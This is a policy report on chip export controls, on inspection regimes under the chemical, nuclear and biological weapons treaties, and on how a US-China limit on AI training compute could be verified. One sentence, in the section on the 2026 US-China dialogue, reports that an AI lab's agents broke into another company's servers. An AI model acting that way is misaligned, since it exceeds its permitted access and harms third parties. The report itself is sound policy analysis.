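Congress no longer wants to rely on allies to align their technology controls voluntarily. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (Match Act), one of the three chip bills planned for the defense bill in December 2026, would give them a deadline.

As introduced in April, the bill covered immersion lithography throughout China and named five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the foundry SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. SMIC uses immersion machines from ASML and Nikon to make chips on its 7-nanometer lines. A Chinese company has developed its own immersion machine, but no outside source has confirmed that a factory uses it for production.

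The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a committee text from April, sets out the process in detail:

1. Within 90 days, US agencies identify the equipment that China cannot match and the factories that need controls.
2. Officials negotiate with the supplier countries and report to Congress after 120 days, including on any incentives that might help.
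3. After 240 days, the agencies either certify that all supplier countries have adopted equivalent controls or list those that have not. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. If any country is on the list, the Commerce Department must apply US controls to its equipment.

For the last step, the text covers foreign machines that contain any controlled American content, or chips presumably made with American technology. The department could also restrict American components that foreign toolmakers need. This would threaten ASML, which builds its machines' light sources in San Diego.

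The text exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which protects South Korean and Taiwanese chip makers there. It also lets the United States lift its controls on a country that adopts its own. If the United States finds that the country has later weakened those controls, even just by granting licenses too easily, it must reimpose its own within 60 days of the finding. An ally could therefore keep its own licensing system but would have little freedom to apply it differently from the United States.

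The Senate version allows 150 days for negotiation and up to 90 more, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so the deadlines could still change.

The late change from a ban on servicing to a license requirement may matter less than it seems. Eastland calls the change a small win for toolmakers, but the Senate version that Zhang describes already required licenses and directed officials to deny them. If the final law keeps that policy, a license requirement will be nearly a ban. If officials can judge each case, ASML might keep much of its repair business in China, and Congress would have closed less of the gap.

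The Dutch government is openly trying to stop the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said so in Beijing on November 25, a week after his government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own tools. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because Chinese toolmakers would gain customers who now have no reason to try their inferior machines.

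Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Germany is home to Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's main suppliers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in disputes among American allies, but it attributes its account to Politico. The White House has not endorsed the bill, although The Korea Times reports that officials gave lawmakers technical advice on it.

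### Agreement or compulsion

Once a government has decided to use compulsion, it is faster than waiting for allies to adopt their own controls. BIS released its equipment rule on December 2, 2024, and foreign toolmakers had to comply by the end of the month. After the US controls of October 7, 2022, Japan took 289 days to bring its own into force, and the Netherlands took 329. Neither would have met the Senate's longest deadline of 240 days, and only Japan would have met the House's 300. The bill therefore calls for allies to move faster than they did in 2023, on measures that would cost their companies more.

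An agreement covers only what its least willing member will accept, whereas the US foreign direct product rule can reach any company that depends on American technology. The rule is especially useful for reaching companies in Taiwan, which belongs to no formal export-control group. But American officials can't inspect a Dutch factory without Dutch consent, and Dutch customs officers have no duty to enforce American law. A government that has agreed to a control can enforce it by searching offices, questioning employees and stopping shipments at the port. Japan did much of this after the Toshiba case, in which its police raided the company.

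The record on how long such coordination lasts is mixed. CoCom lasted 45 years without a treaty because its members feared the same country. Wassenaar has survived for 30 years, but partly because it leaves the hard decisions to its members. The United States can compel foreign companies to comply only while they can't do without American technology, and each time it does so, it gives them another reason to replace that technology. Other countries can also copy this approach. In October 2025 China announced similar extraterritorial controls on foreign products containing its rare earths, then suspended them a month later in a trade truce.

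The House text of the Match Act would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk expects the act to be nearly permanent because no president alone could withdraw its controls. A foreign toolmaker could spend those five years replacing American parts, and an ally that resented the law could wait for it to lapse.

Allies' cooperation depends largely on whether they believe the threat. If Dutch officials expect Washington to carry it out, they have reason to act first, since ASML would lose the Chinese sales anyway and they would at least keep control of licensing. If they expect the White House to delay or to grant generous licenses, they can wait while ASML keeps selling. Šefčovič has offered closer coordination "through dialogue and on an equal footing", but he also says that European controls already work and nothing is leaking. That doesn't answer Washington's complaint, which is about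 sales and repairs that Dutch law allows.

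## How arms-control treaties came to inspect private industry

Toshiba Machine got its milling machines past Japanese officials by misdescribing them, and CoCom had no inspectors to check. Inspectors under the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties visit privately owned plants. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention and failed in 2001.

### Schedules, declarations and inspections

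The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and 193 countries belong to it. Nearly every ingredient of a chemical weapon also has a civilian use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink and becomes mustard agent in one step. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how close they are to a weapon and how much industry uses them. The table draws on the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress.

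| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Sarin, mustard agents | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Many ordinary industrial compounds |
| **Civilian use** | Little or none | Low to moderate | High | High |
| **Yearly amount that triggers a declaration** | 100 g | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
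| **Notice before a routine inspection** | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| **Exports to non-members** | Banned | Banned after three years | Allowed with a certificate of peaceful use | Unrestricted |

The treaty also bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. A government that designs a nerve agent slightly different from those listed still breaks the treaty, whereas Nvidia could legally design chips that fell just below the published US limits.

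Companies report their figures to a national authority, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* gives the timetable. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of the year's end, and forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the year they cover.

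In a routine inspection, OPCW inspectors look at the equipment, take samples and audit the plant's records. Each method covers a weakness of the others. Corrosion-resistant reactors can be a sign of a weapons plant, but a government that doesn't care about safety can use ordinary ones and replace them when they corrode. Samples would usually reveal traces of the agent, unless the plant had cleaned its pipes or made a similar pesticide in them afterwards. In that case, records can show that the plant used more raw material than its declared products needed.

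A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 countries, vote to stop it within 12 hours. The inspectors and the host can then negotiate over access for up to 72 hours, and the inspection lasts at most 84 hours.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses requesting one after a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a building in Douma in 2018, killing about 43 people. A challenge is a public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect looks innocent. The United States also weakened challenge inspections in 1998 with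 a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

The OPCW therefore relies mainly on routine inspections. It had carried out more than 2,800 inspections in 77 countries, over 1,100 of them at commercial plants, according to an older count by openDemocracy. In the years before the pandemic, it inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000 subject to inspection. If it had chosen sites at random, a plant would have had about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a visit (0.95¹⁰), but it visits riskier plants more often.

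### How chemical companies came to support the treaty

In the 1920s the American chemical industry lobbied successfully against ratifying a ban on using chemical weapons. It changed its position after the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of US capacity, began supporting a treaty in 1978. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it did so because the companies no longer made chemical weapons, opposing a ban would have looked terrible, and they preferred to shape the rules rather than have others impose them.

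Chemical companies worried mainly about industrial espionage. A foreign inspector might read a temperature off a control panel or identify a supplier from a label. Negotiators responded with managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see as long as it satisfies their concerns another way. A plant can cover equipment, turn off computers and route inspectors around unrelated work. If it uses a secret catalyst, it can offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between. It can also insist that the chemical analysis show only whether treaty-controlled chemicals are present.

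Governments and companies tested these inspection procedures before governments signed the treaty. Countries held more than 200 trial inspections, including one at an Akzo plant in West Virginia in 1989 that took about 100 hours of staff time and cost the company $10,000. In a 1990 trial at a Monsanto plant in Louisiana, the inspection team included a Monsanto engineer who didn't know the plant and was told to spy on it. In two and a half days he learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The trial was close to a worst case, because he had no inspection duties and the hosts watched him less closely than the rest of the team. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections would add only slightly to espionage, because bribing an employee is easier.

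Companies sometimes wanted more inspections than governments did. In 1991 the manufacturers' associations proposed random visits to any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, which would have spread the burden beyond the mostly Western plants that made listed chemicals. The US government liked the idea at first, then narrowed it because some sensitive military sites would have been open to visits.

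The ban on exports to non-members gave American companies a reason to press their government to join. If the United States stayed out, they would lose foreign customers and suppliers regardless of their own conduct. A White House campaign sheet, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), cites the manufacturers' estimate that $500 million to $600 million of trade a year was at risk. It also says that more than 90 percent of the companies covered would have to do little more than fill in a two-page form each year. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

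The trade at risk was about 0.2 percent of the industry's $292 billion of shipments in 1991. The companies had also supported a treaty long before its terms were final, so the penalty can't explain why they dropped their opposition. The penalty probably mattered more in 1997, when it gave senators a commercial argument for a treaty that many of them distrusted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked better on factories than on governments determined to cheat. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Members added that family of agents to Schedule 1, the treaty's most tightly controlled list, only after this attack.

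### Nuclear accounting and what Iraq hid from it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires all members except the five recognized nuclear powers to place their nuclear material under safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks it through material accounting, which works like a shop's stocktaking. The plant operator records what comes in and goes out, then periodically measures what is there:

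material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and then measures 507 kg. That leaves 500 + 300 − 290 − 507 = 3 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount from which a country could make a bomb, so 3 kg is not alarming in itself and may be measurement error. But a large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kg a year. If its measurements are off by 1 percent, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go missing unnoticed. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved material.

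Supplier countries added export rules after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published guidelines in 1978. Under those guidelines, a supplier should sell reactors, fuel and certain equipment only if the buyer accepts safeguards on them and promises not to use them for explosives. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export licenses.

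Iraq showed how little inspecting declared material could reveal about a country that lied. It belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Meanwhile, it was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. It also bought equipment from Western companies, much of it too ordinary to be on the suppliers' list. Inspectors uncovered the full program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA had always had the power to request special inspections of undeclared sites, but in practice it had inspected only declared ones.

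In 1992 the suppliers added a list of dual-use equipment and agreed to require most buyers to have safeguards on all their nuclear material. Countries that adopt the Additional Protocol, introduced in 1997, also declare their uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, relevant research and exports of listed equipment. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours', and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. The extra declarations also let inspectors compare one country's exports with the equipment another country declares, so a country with a secret plant has to hide the equipment it buys as well as the building.

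More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Brazil has never signed it, and in 2004 refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, which it said contained valuable technology. The two sides agreed on a form of managed access, in which panels hid the centrifuges but inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around them.

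### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The Harvard Sussex Program (2001) argued that these measures would deter violations by making governments less certain that they could keep them secret.

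Drug companies feared for their trade secrets. A sample from a fermentation tank might contain the organism that gave a company its advantage. Dando points out in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, however, that the negotiators' instructions required them to protect commercial information. American companies also became more wary after a badly managed visit in 1994, which the State Department arranged so that Russian officials could see a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The visit was part of an exchange meant to settle doubts about both countries' weapons programs.

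American drug companies accepted declarations and investigations but objected to routine visits. They also wanted to require a three-quarters vote to start an investigation. In a council the size of the OPCW's, that would let 11 countries block an investigation, while the chemical treaty requires 31 to do so.

By 2001 the chairman had a 210-page draft, which needed the consent of all 56 participating countries. A US review found 37 serious problems with it, according to NTI. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the text and the whole approach. He said the draft would not improve verification and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The talks collapsed, and in December the United States demanded that they end for good (Meier, *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC*).

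Trade secrets were only part of the reason. According to the Acronym Institute, some fifty countries wanted to finish the negotiations. They included European countries with large drug industries, so fear of espionage did not by itself force a government to refuse. The Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefense research that inspections might have exposed. Officials also doubted that the inspections would catch anyone, and the concessions to industry had made this doubt more reasonable.

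American drug companies also tested inspections much less than the chemical companies did. The chemical companies' trials began four years before governments signed the chemical weapons treaty. In CSIS (2004), a group of senior industry scientists planned trial inspections to show that inspectors could monitor biological plants without taking trade secrets, but the talks on biological inspections had failed three years earlier.

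### Would the same conditions hold for AI chips?

Chemical manufacturers helped write the rules that would govern them, while nuclear safeguards needed less help from business because governments had built the nuclear industry. AI is closer to chemicals, since private companies own most of the data centers and have nearly all the expertise. Nvidia's location software and the AI labs' promises to admit outside evaluators are a start, but neither tests what a foreign inspector could learn inside a data center. A cloud provider could cheaply run a version of the Monsanto exercise by admitting a mock inspection team that included an engineer from a competitor, then finding out what the engineer had learned.

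An AI lab has more to lose from an inspection that leaks secrets than a chemical company does. The Monsanto engineer learned part of a process, and a competitor would still have had to build a factory, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. But an inspector who only counts chips needs no access to the weights, the code or customers' data, so managed access should work well for checking how many chips a site has. It would be much harder to use for checking what the chips are computing, because that comes closer to revealing the weights, code or data.

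Governments' need to protect their own secrets could be the bigger obstacle. It led them to limit the chemical inspections and was one reason the biological ones failed. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also use AI, and if they rent space in commercial data centers, they may object to inspectors whom the owner would accept.

A country that stayed outside an agreement on AI chips could lose access to them, which would hurt far more than losing 0.2 percent of an industry's sales. Belfield proposes using this threat by letting countries import advanced chips only if they regulate AI labs to an agreed standard. The threat would work on Malaysia or Brazil, but less well on China, which has its own chip makers and recently chose to keep out American chips, and hardly at all on the United States. Suppliers can also waive a penalty for a country they want as a partner. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers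 Group exempted India from its demand for safeguards on all nuclear material, even though the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test.

Chips are easier to count than any of the materials in these treaties. They come in whole numbers, each can have a unique ID, and none is lost in processing. The quantities that matter are also larger relative to the total. Eight kilograms of plutonium is 0.1 percent of what a large reprocessing plant handles in a year, while 760 H100s, about the limit in the US rule on rented compute, would be 0.76 percent of a data center with 100,000 of them. Biological agents are the hardest to count, because a violator can grow a large amount from a few cells and then destroy it.

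Three cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most, but having something to count seems to make the others easier to meet. Inspectors who can compare quantities have less need to examine a company's methods. Otherwise they have to judge what the work is for, which requires access to laboratories and research plans. An agreement on the number of chips would resemble the chemical treaty, whereas one on how labs use them might have more of the biological protocol's problems.

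### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Belfield favors the comparison partly because the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. He counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. This concentration is a good reason to think suppliers could control sales, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors could detect a dangerous use after the sale.

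The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, and the IAEA has used the same 8 kg figure for decades, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI ability. If they halved it every year, then after five years a lab that stayed under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could build what would have taken 32 times as much compute at the start. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still be enforcing a limit that did little to restrict what labs could build. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites. Both have happened to some extent since he wrote in 2024.

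AI models also differ from nuclear weapons in how easily they can be copied. Every additional bomb needs its own plutonium, so a country that steals a design still has most of the work ahead of it. Once a trained model is stolen or openly released, others can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Chip controls can limit who trains such a model and how widely others use it, but they can't remove existing copies.

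Nuclear material has few uses, and few companies handle it. Strict controls on AI chips would impose costs on much more of the economy, and people agree less about what those controls would prevent. The diplomats who negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty knew what a nuclear weapon did, whereas researchers still disagree widely about how much AI training is dangerous.

The nuclear treaty also lets five countries keep their weapons while the other members accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Countries without advanced AI might well refuse similar terms. The chemical treaty is probably the better model for AI in two respects: it applies the same rules to all its members, and its negotiators wrote it for an industry of private companies whose products are mostly harmless.

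In one way chips are easier to control than plutonium. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, while an AI chip is usually out of date within several years. A country cut off from new chips would fall behind as its competitors replaced theirs, even if inspectors never found its old ones.

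## A US-China agreement on compute and how it could be checked

The chemical and nuclear treaties let inspectors into private plants because governments had first agreed on what to ban. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI and have so far only agreed to talk about its risks.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September the leaders set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

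The two governments' accounts of the September meeting largely match, but they differ on what to call the technology. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describe the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words. The White House wrote that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese ministry later said that it "respects the US side's wording", which neither confirms nor denies the American claim. The difference in wording would matter more in a treaty, because "super intelligence" could mean all AI or only systems far more capable than today's.

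Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would trigger the channel and what each side would tell the other. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's in July, a prompt message from Washington could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But Washington would have to know about it first, and California gives labs 15 days to report most serious incidents.

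The accounts of the November meeting differ more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put this in a written statement. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), citing China's state news agency, reports only a general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control.

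An unwritten promise that only one side has described is weak evidence of an agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi both published the view that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders in Shenzhen also issued a written declaration with Russia on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

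Neither side announced a limit on compute. The September lists contain nothing on the number of chips or the size of data centers or training runs, and the reports from Shenzhen mention no such limit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

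### How small a violation could be

Suppose the two governments did agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 percent of full speed, a run of that size takes

10²⁶ / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million H100-hours.

A government could reach the limit by running 100,000 H100s for a month or 8,000 for a year. The table shows the same calculation for other limits, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

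| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 110 MW |

A lower limit rules out more of the dangerous models but is much harder to check. It also requires the leading country to give up more. If training compute kept doubling every six months after GPT-4, the largest American training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP already, so even a limit at that level would stop American labs from doing training runs they can do now.

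Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater would be a well-funded government with skilled engineers, not a company avoiding a fine. They would first locate the chips, then exclude sites too small for a large run, and then check what the remaining sites are doing. The next table adds a count at the foundry and a search for undeclared sites, and lists what each party would have to supply.

| | Count chips at the foundry | Register and locate them | Inspect data centers | Check workloads | Look for undeclared sites |
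|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip maker and foundry** | Production and scrap records | An ID and key in each chip | Help in recognizing dummy chips | Secure firmware or added processors | Reports of missing chips |
| **Cloud provider** | Nothing | Inventories and transfers | Access and room for cameras | Chip-hours and network data | Reports of suspicious customers |
| **AI lab** | Nothing | Inventory of chips it owns | Access to its own sites | Records of its runs, and some code | Protection for whistleblowers |
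| **Government** | Access to foundries | Customs records | Consent, including for state sites | A data center both sides trust | Grid data, imagery and intelligence |
| **Secrets at risk** | Production yields, customers' orders | Who owns how much | Layout and security | Code, data and weights | Intelligence sources |
| **Maturity** | Feasible now, but no treaty does it | Early products | Feasible now | Partly ready, partly years away | Good for large sites only |

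### From the foundry to the register

Inspectors at a foundry would check that the number of chips that passed testing and the number scrapped add up to the number on the wafers. A foundry could cheat by recording working chips as scrap, so the inspectors would have to see the scrap destroyed. Small errors would matter, because one percent of the AI chips that American companies planned to make in 2026 is about 69,000, enough for eight secret runs a year of 10²⁶ FLOP each even if the chips were no faster than H100s.

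The makers of high-bandwidth memory could provide a second count of chips. If each chip needs five stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered 5 million stacks, the packaging plants should have produced about a million chips. Anyone trying to cheat would then have to falsify the records of two or three companies, possibly in different countries.

Foundries would worry most about revealing their yields, meaning the share of chips that work, because customers and competitors could use them to estimate costs. The inspectors could keep the yields confidential and report only the total number of working chips to the two governments.

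The harder problem politically is that TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. There is a precedent for inspections in Taiwan despite its disputed status. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear material under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

After leaving the foundry, each chip would need an entry in a register that recorded its owner, its location and eventually its destruction. Location checks could test the entries between inspections. Each government would probably refuse to tell the other where all its military computers are. It could instead hand over an encrypted list of its chips and decrypt only the entries that inspectors picked at random. It would then reveal only a few locations at a time, and it could not change the list after learning which entries had been picked.

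### Accounting for what the chips did

Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often make up for missing technology, but a correct count doesn't show what the chips are computing.

One method is compute accounting, in which a data center records everything its chips do to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 70 million, so the site has to account for slightly more than two thirds of its chip-hours, which seems manageable for a single site.

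Checking becomes much harder if a cheat can combine unexplained chip time from many sites. With ten such sites, the unexplained time has to stay below about 3 percent. The world's stock of chips in January 2026, about 15 million H100-equivalents, could supply about 32 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and a forbidden run would need only 0.2 percent of that. No accounting system is likely to be that accurate, so an agreement would also have to make it difficult to split a run across distant sites.

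The records also have to be true. A verifier could check them by rerunning parts of some recorded jobs and comparing the results. The lab would have to commit to its results before knowing which jobs the verifier would pick, for example by depositing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it was calculated from. Rerunning a job may give slightly different results because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, so the verifier would need to allow for small differences.

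Rerunning a lab's job requires the lab's code and often its model weights. Neither country would send these to a computer the other controlled, so Scher and Thiergart propose a data center that both sides trust not to leak. They call this "a tall order". Both governments would have to inspect its chips, software and building, and each would still suspect that the other had found a way in.

Less intrusive checks give less certainty. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of a limit, without looking at any code. With a limit of 70 million chip-hours, a provider might send the first warning at 20 million. This system could be in place fairly soon. But a customer could avoid the warning by dividing its work among several providers, and a government that owns the data center could tell the operator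 not to send it.

Another signal is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. AI work consists largely of these instructions, so a high share helps distinguish it from climate modeling. But training and answering users' requests use the same kind of arithmetic, so this signal seems better at detecting AI than at detecting a forbidden training run.

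### Limiting the connections between chips

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data links especially promising. Inspectors would allow, say, 128 chips to exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data. Sending 100,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each would take only 0.4 megabytes per second.

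Training a large model across several groups of chips requires much more bandwidth between them, because in ordinary training the groups have to combine their changes to the model after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, those changes amount to 800 gigabytes. One exchange over a link of 1 megabyte per second would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, so the groups could complete only about 40 steps in a year. Large runs have typically taken 100,000 steps or more.

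The method reveals nothing about a lab's code, but it works only while distributed training remains inefficient. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges data 500 times less often. If it worked for a model of this size, the groups could complete about 20,000 steps a year through the same slow link, and compressing the data would allow several times more. The researchers tested DiLoCo only on models with up to 400 million parameters, a thousandth of the size in this example. Even so, limits on data links would need a much larger safety margin now than a few years ago, and inspectors might have to tighten them as training methods improved.

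### Building the checks into the chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or server that helps check or enforce a rule on its use. The most useful one for a limit on training would be a tamper-resistant meter that counts the chip's operations. Ansari compares three designs.

The first design, by Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and essential parts of the chip stop when the allowance runs out unless someone issues a new license. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable many blocks, but the blocks are spread over the chip and have no common shield.

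The second design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate "guarantee processor" inside a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. All instructions and data pass through this processor, which can count operations, save samples of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker only has to defeat that enclosure. Nobody has yet published how much the design would slow the AI chip down.

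The cheapest design adapts the H100's existing counters, which a determined owner can access through the chip's firmware. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers mostly cooperate, and the sealed design for treaties.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take about 4 more years. If the work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in 2024 about one version of FlexHEG, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips. The estimates differ partly because a retrofit avoids the wait for new chips to replace old ones. But technicians would still have to visit every data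 center and fit the device to millions of chips.

A government could probably break into any chip it owned, given enough time. Ansari argues that the aim should be tamper-evident hardware, which shows inspectors that someone has opened it, rather than hardware that nobody can open. The IAEA's seals work this way. Such hardware would be enough if inspectors could examine a random sample of chips and a cheating government could not repair the damage.

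Licensing is especially awkward between rivals. Beijing would never accept licenses that Washington alone issued, and if every license needed both governments' approval, either could shut down the other's data centers by refusing. A meter that only reports violations would deter cheating less directly, but it is probably the only kind both countries could accept, because it would give neither that power.

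The US-China dialogue is supposed to discuss testing models, and some existing security features could help with that. Nvidia's chips have a "confidential computing" mode that hides code and data from the computer's operator. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it could let a foreign evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, while also keeping the evaluator's questions secret. They doubt that current chips could resist a determined government, so neither side should use the mode yet for its most valuable models.

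### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP over a year would need about 11 megawatts, roughly as much as 9,000 American homes use. Grid records or infrared images of waste heat could reveal a new building with that demand. But a government could put the chips in a factory that already used far more power, or on a military base with its own generator. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period would need 110 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took far too little power to stand out. Ansari reports that it used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

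Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the foundry than rely on finding secret data centers. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, because a large training run needs skilled staff who know what they are building. Both methods seem more likely to work in a country where employees can leave and talk to journalists.

Intelligence agencies could look for purchases of transformers, cooling equipment and network switches that don't match any declared site. But showing their evidence might expose a source, and a government that accuses its rival without showing evidence may not convince anyone else. The agreement would need a procedure for visiting suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one, but no country has ever used it.

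Combining several methods can make up for the weaknesses of each. Five independent methods that each had a 30 percent chance of detecting a secret run would together have about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵). In practice the methods are not independent, because a government that took chips from a foundry before anyone registered them would evade the register, the location checks and the routine inspections. An accurate count at the foundry therefore matters more than any later check.

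### Who would run the checks

The two governments could inspect each other without creating an international organization. For 13 years, under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. But chips fit in a suitcase, so inspectors would need to go inside the factory. Most of the relevant factories are in third countries, which would want a say in the rules.

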